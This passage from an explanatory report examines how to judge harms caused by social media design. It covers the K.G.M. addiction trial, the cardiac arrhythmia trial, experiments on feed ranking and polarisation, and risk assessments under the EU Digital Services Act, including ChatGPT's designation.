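Outsiders learned about the 30-point comment, the fear of losing users and the reason for rejecting a fix only from the internal documents. But leaked documents are a selection, and Gizmodo, which published some of these, called them an "unfiltered, if fragmented" view of Facebook's ranking. They also go out of date. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, a reaction emoji was worth between zero and two points by September 2020, so anyone who relied on the weight of five would have been describing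 an old version of the ranking.

Many of the warnings came from staff whose job was to find problems, and a memo from one of them does not establish what the company as a whole believed. A company that never studies its harms will have fewer such memos, so an assessor who counts warnings could mistake it for a safer one. Most importantly, evidence that staff expected harm does not show that the harm happened.

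This last gap was central to the first American trial over addictive social media design. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted as a child and that the addiction had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. The Daily Journal reported that the jury also found malice and awarded punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, which brought the totals to $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube.

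In American law, Section 230 largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers built their case on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict. She found "substantial evidence" that YouTube's features maximised engagement "to the point of creating addiction", regardless of the content, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. A press release from the plaintiff's lawyers, Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), quotes her as finding enough evidence that Meta showed "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors.

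The jury mostly decided questions about the companies' conduct. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube has seven questions, and only two are about whether YouTube's negligence and its failure to warn were each "a substantial factor" in harming K.G.M. The other five cover negligence, what YouTube knew or should have known, and whether it should have warned users. Internal documents can be strong evidence on those five, but they cannot show how K.G.M. would have fared without autoplay.

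Meta disputed causation in two ways. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single ...". According to heise online's *"Addictive": Meta Platforms does not accept verdict*, Meta also argued after the trial that the evidence had regularly tied the plaintiff's harm to the content she saw. If so, Section 230 would apply.

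The argument about content also matters outside court because it describes a different path to harm. If endless scrolling harms users by keeping them up at night, changing what the videos are about will not help much. Removing autoplay may help only by reducing how many harmful videos a user sees if the videos themselves are the cause. A platform could test this by switching off autoplay for a random group without changing how it selects videos. A jury has to decide what harmed one particular person without the results of that experiment.

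The verdict is modest evidence about feeds in general. Jurors had to find that negligence was a substantial factor in one woman's harm, which allows for other causes, and they split 10–2 on negligence in the platforms' design. Kuhl's ruling adds limited weight, because a judge considering such a motion asks whether the evidence could support the verdict, without deciding the case again. Neither she nor the jury estimated how many other users the features had harmed.

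Meta filed a notice of appeal in July 2026. YouTube, which argued at trial that it is not a social media platform, followed less than a week later, according to KIRO 7's *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict*. Both appeals appear to be pending.

Settlements have kept other juries from testing the same links. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every American state and territory and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the second Los Angeles trial ended in settlements soon after jury selection began. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test cases to start in March 2027.

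## Checking how far a judgement from mechanism can be trusted

An explanation of how a design leads to a harm or a benefit can look convincing at every step and still be wrong. In a well-known example, doctors expected a heart treatment to save lives, and it did not.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have premature beats, which start in the heart's lower chambers before the next normal beat is due. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson et al., 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for cardiac death. Certain drugs suppress the beats, so it seemed that they would also prevent deaths. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors prescribed the drugs without verified evidence that they prevented deaths.

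The trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, but only if a drug had already suppressed their premature beats. The first link in the chain therefore held for everyone in the trial. After an average of ten months, these were the deaths among patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or their placebos:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
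| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused roughly 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients. Doctors knew that premature beats predicted death, and had inferred that suppressing the beats would prevent it. But the beats could have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, and the drugs evidently had some other dangerous effect, which Echt and colleagues could not identify. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves an early indicator but worsens the outcome.

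Non-lethal problems were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had little warning. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes an earlier warning from a 1980 trial of a related drug, lorcainide, in which 9 of 49 treated patients died, compared with one on placebo. The investigators put this down to chance and did not publish the results until 1993.

The error was discovered because the harm was large and appeared quickly. By Lehr's rule, a trial would need only about 380 patients per group to detect a difference in deaths this large. An equally mistaken belief about a feed's effect on wellbeing could go unnoticed for years.

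### Incomplete, weak and offset paths

A simple calculation shows how a judgement based on one path can be wrong even when every link in it is real. If effects are small and roughly proportional, the effect along a path is the product of the effects at each link, and the total effect is the sum over all the paths.

In the invented feed, suppose the ranking delays bedtime by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of delay lowers wellbeing by 0.1. The sleep path then costs users 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing. Here is what happens if one link is weaker than the assessor thinks, or if the ranking also does users some good by showing them videos they enjoy:

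| Case | Sleep path | Enjoyment path | Total effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor's story | −0.02 | left out | −0.02 |
| Bedtime matters only a fifth as much | −0.004 | 0 | −0.004 |
| Enjoyment offsets most of the loss | −0.02 | +0.015 | −0.005 |
| Enjoyment more than offsets the loss | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.01 |

In the last row, the assessor is right about sleep but wrong about the feed as a whole. The effect on sleep may still be worth fixing, because the company could stop rewarding minutes watched after midnight and keep most of the enjoyment. Some people may also lose a lot of sleep and enjoy the videos no more than anyone else, which the average would not show.

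### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

Critics of feeds that rank by engagement have often proposed showing the newest posts first. Tech Policy Press mentions Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked its internal documents, as one of them. These critics reason that divisive posts attract engagement, so a feed that ignores engagement should show fewer of them and leave people less hostile.

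Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested this with Meta's cooperation on more than 20,000 Facebook users and more than 20,000 Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group on each platform had a chronological feed while the rest kept the usual ranking. One hypothesis, listed in Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), was that the chronological feed would reduce *affective polarisation* (dislike of people who support the other party).

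On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced content from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1% of what people saw, and content from sources on the other side from 20.7% to 18.7%. It cut uncivil content by almost half but increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Users also spent much less time on both platforms. But affective polarisation, polarisation over issues, knowledge of the news and turnout did not change significantly.

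One possible explanation is that the changes in content offset each other, and another is that they matter little to the average person. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) supports the second explanation for at least one kind of content. In that experiment, also from the 2020 election, researchers cut what users saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no measurable effect on attitudes. The average user saw little of this material to begin with. But exposure was highly concentrated, so the lack of an average effect is weak evidence about the few people who saw a lot of it.

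Guess and colleagues' experiment was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarisation of about 0.032 standard deviations. An effect that grew by 0.02 a year, like the harm in the invented feed, would have reached only 0.005 in three months. Iyer reports that the researchers thought three months might be too short. They also noted that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic.

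Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later criticised the experiment's comparison group in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They noted that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking during the experiment, some meant to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using another Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% after election day, when about seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks remained. The comparison group's algorithmic feed may therefore have looked more trustworthy than it usually was.

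Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently and that the periods do not match exactly. Their evidence is about exposure, so it does not directly overturn the null result on polarisation. But if the emergency ranking produced a calmer feed than the ordinary one, the two groups' feeds were more alike than usual, which made an effect harder to find. The experiment is good evidence that switching Facebook users to a chronological feed in late 2020 would not have quickly made them much less hostile.

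### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested the narrower claim that seeing hostile political posts makes people more hostile. The researchers worked without X's help, using a browser extension that reordered the feed as each participant opened it.

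A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days of normal use, one experiment moved the flagged posts far down the feed for a week, and a parallel experiment inserted extra ones. Each had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study. Afterwards they rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

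| Change to the feed | Effect on warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The two effects are about the same size in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them, although both intervals come close to zero. In a closing survey, 74% of participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

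Piccardi and colleagues equate the effect of seeing fewer hostile posts with about three years of rising polarisation in the United States. That comparison describes the size of the effect but not how long it lasts. The effect cannot keep growing at the same rate, because 2.1 degrees a week would add up to about 110 degrees in a year on a scale that stops at 100. It has to level off or fade, and a one-week experiment cannot show which.

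*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) ran a longer test, assigning 9,386 people to normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from credible sources. Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, and a broader polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Effects on wellbeing were not significant, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

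Stray and colleagues found an effect of 1.5 degrees after months, while Piccardi and colleagues found 2.1 degrees after a week. The interventions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the effect grows steadily. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured a settled effect, because platforms' experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months. But political attitudes may take longer to settle than habits of use. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so the study probably underestimates what a platform could achieve.

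### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with any experiment that only removes something. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

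For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching on the algorithm moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even though that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants.

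The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and people who had just switched to it were more likely to follow such accounts. Anyone who later switched back would keep seeing those accounts in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out another explanation, that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to the algorithm for reasons the survey did not measure.

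If they are right about the accounts, the 2020 experiment on Facebook could have found no effect even if years of algorithmic ranking had changed Facebook's users. It measured what happens when people stop using the algorithmic feed, but a regulator may want to know what happened when they started.

Affective polarisation did not change significantly in either direction on X. An assessor who predicted that the algorithm would make users hate the other party would have been wrong on this measure, and might have missed the algorithm's effect on users' opinions. The University of St.Gallen suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks. That may be true, but an assessor could say the same about almost any null result, so the explanation needs support from a longer experiment before it counts in the theory's favour.

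None of these experiments can show what happens when a platform changes the feed for everyone. If a new ranking formula led politicians to write harsher posts, as Facebook's researchers heard from Poland, both the treatment and control groups would see them. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their extension did, partly because creators would adapt. Their prediction is plausible, but it is also a judgement from mechanism.

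### Do causal claims need a mechanism?

Suppose a ten-year trial found that the invented feed lowers wellbeing, but nobody could work out how. Would that show that the feed is harmful?

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that causal claims need two kinds of support, a view philosophers call the Russo-Williamson thesis. One is evidence of *difference-making*, meaning that the effect becomes more or less likely when the cause is present. The other is evidence of a mechanism linking cause and effect. Knowing the mechanism makes it less likely that a correlation comes from some third factor. Comparing outcomes is still necessary, because another mechanism might offset the first and only a comparison can reveal the net result.

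In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning in Health Care Decision Making* (2011), Jeremy Howick disputes the need for a mechanism, arguing that high-quality controlled studies can establish an effect on their own. Doctors have used many effective treatments without knowing how they worked. Insisting on a mechanism can also lead to avoidable deaths. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis showed that deaths in a Vienna maternity clinic fell sharply once doctors washed their hands in chlorinated lime, but many of his colleagues rejected his explanation, which came before the germ theory of disease.

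Howick also has two objections to reasoning from mechanisms to outcomes. People often know only part of the mechanism, and mechanisms are complex and can respond to an intervention in unexpected ways. The arrhythmia drugs illustrate both. He still accepts such reasoning as evidence when the known mechanism is reasonably complete and the assessor has taken its complexity into account.

The two sides are closer than they appear. Phyllis Illari argued in *Mechanistic Evidence* (2011) that the thesis requires evidence of two things, which can come from the same kind of study. A good trial can supply some of both, since ruling out other explanations makes it more likely that some mechanism exists. On that reading, the ten-year trial might satisfy Russo and Williamson.

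For feeds, their point of agreement is probably more important. On either view, a plausible mechanism without evidence about outcomes does not establish that a feed is harmful, unless the mechanism meets Howick's rather demanding conditions. The sleep path in the invented feed would not meet them yet, because nobody has checked what else the ranking does. A regulator may still have good reason to act before anyone has established the harm, depending on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

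### Hansen and Tickner's review of false alarms

If judgements from mechanism were usually wrong, we would expect many cases where regulators acted on a danger that turned out not to exist. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms in health and environmental regulation. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if the government had acted as a precaution and the action later proved unnecessary.

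Only four cases met that definition: the American response to swine flu in 1976, restrictions on saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight. Hansen and Tickner put most of the others in one of these groups:

- real risks, where the evidence still pointed to a danger
- cases where "the jury is still out"
- unregulated alarms, where people raised a concern but the government did not regulate
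- risk-risk trade-offs, where the action reduced one danger but created or increased another

They concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution, because false alarms are rare compared with dangers that regulators missed.

The review is a useful answer to anyone who cites a long list of supposed false alarms without checking it, but 4 out of 88 is not an error rate, because the review covers only cases that somebody had complained about. Nobody knows how many unnecessary rules attracted no complaint. Researchers may also stop studying a product after a ban, so a mistake can go unnoticed. Some of the undecided cases could still turn out to be false alarms.

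The definition is also too narrow for judging mechanisms. If the government ignores experts' prediction of a harm and the harm never appears, the prediction was wrong, but Hansen and Tickner would class the case as an unregulated alarm. Many of the alarms rested on animal experiments or population data as well as on a proposed mechanism. The arrhythmia trial is just as unrepresentative in the other direction, since the failure of the reasoning made it famous.

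Studying a mechanism can cause a false alarm, but it can also correct one, as it did with saccharin. In 1977 American regulators proposed banning the sweetener because rats that ate large amounts of it developed bladder tumours. Later research traced the tumours to crystals that form in rats' urine under conditions that do not occur in people, so the result in rats did not apply to humans. The United States took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000.

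### Checks that raise or lower trust

Neither record gives a general rate at which judgements from mechanism are right, so an assessor has to examine the particular path. These checks would catch many of the errors described above:

- Find the link that rests only on correlation and test it by changing something. For the arrhythmia drugs, this was the link from premature beats to death. For the invented feed, it may be the link from later bedtimes to lower wellbeing.
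- Put a number on each link and multiply them. If even generous guesses give a tiny effect, the path is probably too weak to matter much.
- Ask someone who doubts the claim to list the feature's other effects, including good ones. The supporters of a chronological feed might have been less confident if they had expected more untrustworthy content.
- Change the suspected cause in both directions. Roughly equal and opposite effects, as with hostile posts on X, raise trust. If adding the cause has an effect and removing it does not, look for something that persists, such as the accounts people follow.
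- Write down the prediction before collecting the data. Guess and colleagues had done so, which is why readers can tell that their hypothesis about polarisation failed.
- Check that the mechanism operates in the case at hand, especially if the evidence comes from another platform, an older version or a different group of users.

A failed prediction should lower trust only as far as the test could have detected the effect. For example, an assessor might think there is a 50% chance that algorithmic ranking raises polarisation by 0.02 standard deviations a year and a 50% chance that it has no effect. If the effect exists and leaving the algorithm reverses it at the same speed, a three-month experiment should show a difference of 0.005 standard deviations.

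An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.032 has only about a 7% chance of detecting one of 0.005. It would therefore produce a null result about 93% of the time if the claim is true and 95% if it is false. After a null result, the assessor should lower a 50% probability that the claim is true to about 49%. If the claim had been that ranking raises polarisation by 0.1 within three months, the same result would have almost ruled it out.

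## Carrying out a systemic risk assessment under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" any systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services, including risks of harms that nobody has measured yet. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains that this duty concerns a platform's systems, not individual posts. A recommender system that spreads illegal posts widely is a systemic risk, for example, while a single illegal post is a matter for moderators.

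### Who must assess, and when

The duty applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". A service must complete its first assessment within four months of the Commission's notice of designation. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks.

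For harms that surface late, the pre-launch assessment matters most, because the feature is still easy to change. But the company must decide whether the impact is likely to be critical before doing the assessment, and the Act does not define "critical". The company behind the invented feed might regard ranking by predicted minutes as a routine update and leave it for the next yearly assessment, when millions of people could already be using it.

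### What the assessment must cover

Article 34 lists four groups of systemic risk, which Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) sets out in plain terms:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including children's rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious negative consequences for physical and mental wellbeing

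The invented feed's harm belongs mainly in the last group. Article 34 does not mention addictive design, but Isola's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* cites recital 83 in the Act's preamble, which names interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions" as a source of risk to wellbeing.

A platform's duty to reduce a risk begins when the risk arises. For every group of risks except illegal content, the Act covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a platform cannot wait until the harm has happened. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, also distinguishes a risk of harm from harm that has occurred.

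The platform must then examine how five factors influence the risks:

- its recommender systems and other algorithms
- its content moderation
- its terms and conditions, and how it enforces them
- its advertising systems
- its use of data

It also has to consider deliberate manipulation, such as fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. Its assessment must account for how severe and how probable each risk is.

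An assessor who follows this list will cover much of the mechanism. The list omits the company's incentives, though the advertising system is a strong clue to what they are. The Board has since named incentives as a factor, noting that a business model built on maximising time spent may lead a company to make design choices that worsen the risks.

### Mitigation, records and publication

Article 35 requires the platform to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The Act's examples include changing the design of the service, testing and adapting the recommender system, and offering parental controls. The platform must also consider how each measure would affect fundamental rights such as freedom of expression.

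The platform must keep the supporting documents for each assessment for at least three years, which is a short time for some late-surfacing harms. The company behind the invented feed could have thrown away the records of its launch assessment more than five years before the outside team's eight and a half years ended.

The Commission and the national regulator receive the assessment soon after the platform finishes it, but the public may not see it until much later. Article 42 allows the platform to publish it up to three months after receiving an independent auditor's report. According to the European Commission, the Act applied to the first 19 designated services from August 2023, and their audit reports were due about a year later. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) dates the first published assessments, from companies such as TikTok and Meta, to about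 the end of 2024. Outsiders therefore had to wait roughly 15 months to read assessments of these services, which change weekly.

A platform may remove information from the public version if, for example, it is confidential or publishing it would harm users. The European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act* adds that redactions should be exceptional and that the platform must justify each one to the regulators.

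The duty combines questions about mechanism, outcomes and the operator's care:

| Part of the duty | What it mainly tests | Example for the invented feed |
|---|---|---|
| Design, functioning and the five factors | Mechanism | Does ranking by minutes keep people up late? |
| "Foreseeable" effects | Mechanism | What would years of late nights probably do? |
| "Actual" effects | Outcomes | Do people on the new ranking report lower wellbeing? |
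| Severity and probability | Mechanism and outcomes | How bad is the loss, and for how many people? |
| "Effective" mitigation | Outcomes, or an early link in the mechanism | Do reminders get anyone to bed earlier? |
| Diligence, timing, records and publication | Operator's care | Did staff look into sleep before launch, and keep their notes? |

A platform can meet the requirements in the last row by being organised, but it needs data to show that a safeguard is effective. The published assessments are weakest on this point.

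### Working one line of a scoring table

The Act does not prescribe a scoring method, but the platforms use broadly similar ones. They estimate the *inherent risk*, the risk before any safeguards, then judge how far their safeguards reduce it to arrive at a *residual risk*. According to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026), X describes inherent risk as "a function of probability and severity". Google (2025) assesses inherent risk, then its own "preparedness", and then identifies mitigations. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* describes a Facebook assessment in which Meta identified 122 risks and scored each one before and after its existing controls.

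Suppose the company behind the invented feed scores severity and probability from 1 to 5 and multiplies them:

inherent risk = severity × probability

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − share of the risk that safeguards remove)

It rates a residual risk below 5 as low, from 5 up to 10 as medium, and 10 or more as high. For compulsive late-night use by teenagers, it gives severity 4 and probability 4, so the inherent risk is 16. Its safeguards are a daily time limit that users can dismiss and an optional reminder to take a break. The rating depends on how much credit these get:

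| Share of the risk removed | Residual risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (the company's guess) | 6.4 | Medium |
| 37.5% | 10 | High |
| 5% | 15.2 | High |
| 1% | 15.8 | High |

The last two rows are based on real figures. *Measuring Risk* (2026), by the technology policy research institute KGI, compared EU risk assessments with documents from American lawsuits against Meta and TikTok. In one case, new screen-time tools had reduced usage by no more than 5%. Meta had also correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use optional break reminders. If only 1% of users turn on a reminder and the risk is spread evenly among users, even a perfect reminder removes only 1% of the risk.

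These conversions are rough. A 5% cut in total minutes might do more good than it appears to if all of it comes after midnight, and a reminder would help more if the heaviest users were the ones who chose it. But a reader can test the company's rating without an exact figure. The safeguards have to remove more than 37.5% of the risk to bring it below high, so unless the company can point to a test that found an effect of about that size, it is guessing that the risk is medium.

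The inherent score can also understate slow harms. An assessor who looks only at the invented feed's first eight weeks might give severity 1. The inherent risk would then be 4, a low rating, before the company has credited any safeguard. After five years, a feed with 45 million users would have put about 270,000 more people in a very bad state. An assessor who considered that number might well choose a severity of 4 or 5. The Act requires platforms to consider severity but does not specify over what period.

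In *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues argue that the Act gives too little detail on how to assess effects on fundamental rights. They propose a decision tree in which assessors record an effect's duration and reversibility as well as its severity, which would make slow harms harder to overlook. They developed the tool in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using invented users, so nobody yet knows whether it would improve a platform's assessment.

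### Compulsive use in TikTok's and Instagram's reports

Isola compared the reports that TikTok, Instagram and Facebook produced from 2023 to 2025, and found that TikTok and Instagram handled compulsive use quite differently:

| Year | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Ten risks, none explicitly about excessive use | No separate risk for addictive design |
| 2024 | Adds a risk related to "age-appropriate content and online well-being" | No separate risk |
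| 2025 | Twelve risks, one of them now "related to online engagement" | No separate risk; wellbeing counts towards the severity of other risks |

In 2024 TikTok listed among its safeguards a daily screen-time setting of 60 minutes, which was on by default for minors and optional for adults, and interruptions to long sessions. It also listed new community guidelines, information about online wellbeing and a Youth Council. Its 2025 report listed largely the same safeguards, plus additional specialist teams. Isola notes that the new category appeared a few months after the Commission opened an investigation into TikTok's design, and suspects that the timing was not a coincidence, though TikTok did not make the connection itself.

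TikTok's 2025 report lists "extended use of the Platform" among the possible effects on younger users' mental wellbeing, "depending on the specific circumstances and/or choices of the individual". That phrase leaves out what the feed does to make extended use more likely. Individual circumstances and choices surely matter, but an assessor tracing how extended use comes about would also examine the feed.

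Meta said Instagram has no separate category for effects on physical and mental health because they can arise from every kind of problem it assesses. It counts them in the severity score of each problem instead. This makes some sense for bullying, where a separate wellbeing score might count the same harm twice. It works badly for someone who watches harmless videos until 3 a.m., because most of the problem areas in the Facebook assessment that Tech Policy Press described corresponded to Meta's rules about what people may post, and these videos don't break those rules. The Board's 2026 report says that recommender systems based on engagement may lead to addiction-like behaviour even when none of the content is harmful.

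Instagram's approach therefore gives compulsive use no separate inherent or residual score for readers to question. TikTok has a category for it, but that doesn't necessarily let outsiders check the scoring. For example, ECNL found that TikTok reported a residual risk of "Medium in Year 3" for fundamental rights without substantive information on the assessment behind it. Nobody outside TikTok can recalculate that rating as in the table above, because the severity, the probability and the effect of the safeguards are missing.

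According to KGI, Meta and TikTok collect detailed figures on young people's time spent, late-night use and patterns of compulsive use, but include very little of this in their published EU assessments. KGI also found that both companies promote features such as screen-time limits and break reminders without showing that they work. Isola found no concrete measures against excessive use in Meta's reports. KGI and Isola may both be right if Meta describes these features under other headings, such as the protection of teenagers.

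If the companies keep to the earlier timetable, they will publish their 2026 reports around the end of November 2026.

### Critics, and what the platforms and the Commission answer

Two civil-society groups had already raised KGI's complaint about safeguards. When the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy reviewed the first round of reports in 2025, they found very little data on whether safeguards worked. They acknowledged that the lack of a fixed format might have helped platforms find problems that a rigid one would have missed, but they thought the Commission had by then seen enough reports to set a more consistent structure.

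Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which looked at risks to civic discourse and elections, called the second round of assessments "a consolidation rather than a step in a learning process". It recommended that platforms publish measurable indicators so that outsiders can verify what the safeguards achieve. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, asked for assessments to focus on platform design. Isola described much of the platforms' compliance as largely symbolic.

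Verfassungsblog reports that TikTok has rejected similar criticism from the Commission, calling its preliminary findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform". The European Commission (2026) wrote that the assessments "clearly lead to improvements", and it can use its enforcement powers against platforms whose assessments are not diligent or whose safeguards do not work.

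TikTok's new category is some improvement, since a company is more likely to work on a risk that it has written down. But it is weak evidence that users are better off, because the safeguards barely changed the following year. The critics' evidence is also limited, because they compare internal documents with the public versions of the assessments, and a platform may have given regulators figures that it removed before publication. If so, the platform has measured the problem, but readers still cannot check its conclusion.

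### The Board's yearly reports

Article 35 also requires the Board, together with the Commission, to report every year on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them. The Board published its first report on 18 November 2025 and its second on 1 July 2026.

The first report already mentioned the addictive nature of social media, according to *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by the Polish regulator UKE. UKE described the safeguards in the report as "effective", but the Board wrote that neither edition singles out any safeguard as a "best" or even a "good" practice, because the Act is still at an early stage. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), an academic critique of the first report, argued that the Board needs to examine the platforms' assessments critically and draw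 on in-depth work by researchers and civil society.

The second report moves a little in that direction. It draws on assessments from 25 services and includes risks that the platforms left out but several independent experts had corroborated. The platforms themselves noted that compulsive use can affect relationships, productivity, mental stability and attention span. Shein, an online shop, mentioned unlimited scrolling and compulsive spending. Zalando, a fashion retailer, gave one of the clearest accounts of a mechanism. It described a feedback loop in which engagement makes recommendations more accurate, which can expose users repeatedly to the same beauty standards and harm their mental wellbeing over time.

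The Board says its report is neither guidance on compliance nor a judgement of any platform, but it gives assessors a useful warning about mitigation scores. A safeguard may be common because it is cheap or easy to build, and a platform's mention of screen-time tools does not show that they reduce any risk. The Board also relays a request from civil-society groups that platforms publish the results of A/B tests, which compare random groups of users on different versions of a feature. These results could replace the company's 60% guess in the scoring table with a measurement.

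Later editions will also draw on enforcement decisions. The Commission's decision against the online marketplace Temu in May 2026 was the first to find a breach of the risk assessment rules.

### ChatGPT's designation

The Act now covers at least part of a major chatbot. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties this brings, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' physical and mental wellbeing.

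The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. They are only part of its user base, and many conversations never involve a search.

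If chat assistants cause harms that surface late, such as growing dependence on the assistant, those harms may well come from ordinary conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including conversation in the risk assessment, because Article 34 covers a service's "related systems" and the chat function could be one. The Commission has said it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable". But Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. OpenAI could try to separate search from chat in the same way, and its first assessment would then leave out much of what people use ChatGPT for.

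The assessment will also have to cover advertising. A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. Advertising systems are among the five factors in Article 34, so OpenAI must consider how its own might influence the risks. An assessor would want to know whether the company earns more when conversations last longer, since that would give it an incentive to prolong them.

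If OpenAI's audit takes as long as the audits of the first 19 services did, the company might not have to publish its first assessment until about April 2028.

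## How the European Commission has judged platforms' risk assessments

The European Commission has begun to rule on whether platforms assess and reduce their risks well enough. These are its main findings from February to mid-November 2026:

| Date | Platform | Subject | What the Commission mainly judged | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Mechanism, diligence and safeguards | Preliminary |
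| 28 May | Temu | Illegal products | Diligence, with test purchases as evidence | Final, €200 million fine |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Mechanism, diligence and safeguards | Preliminary |
| 20 July | AliExpress | Illegal products | Diligence and safeguards | Final, €550 million fine |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" | Mechanism, diligence and safeguards | Preliminary |
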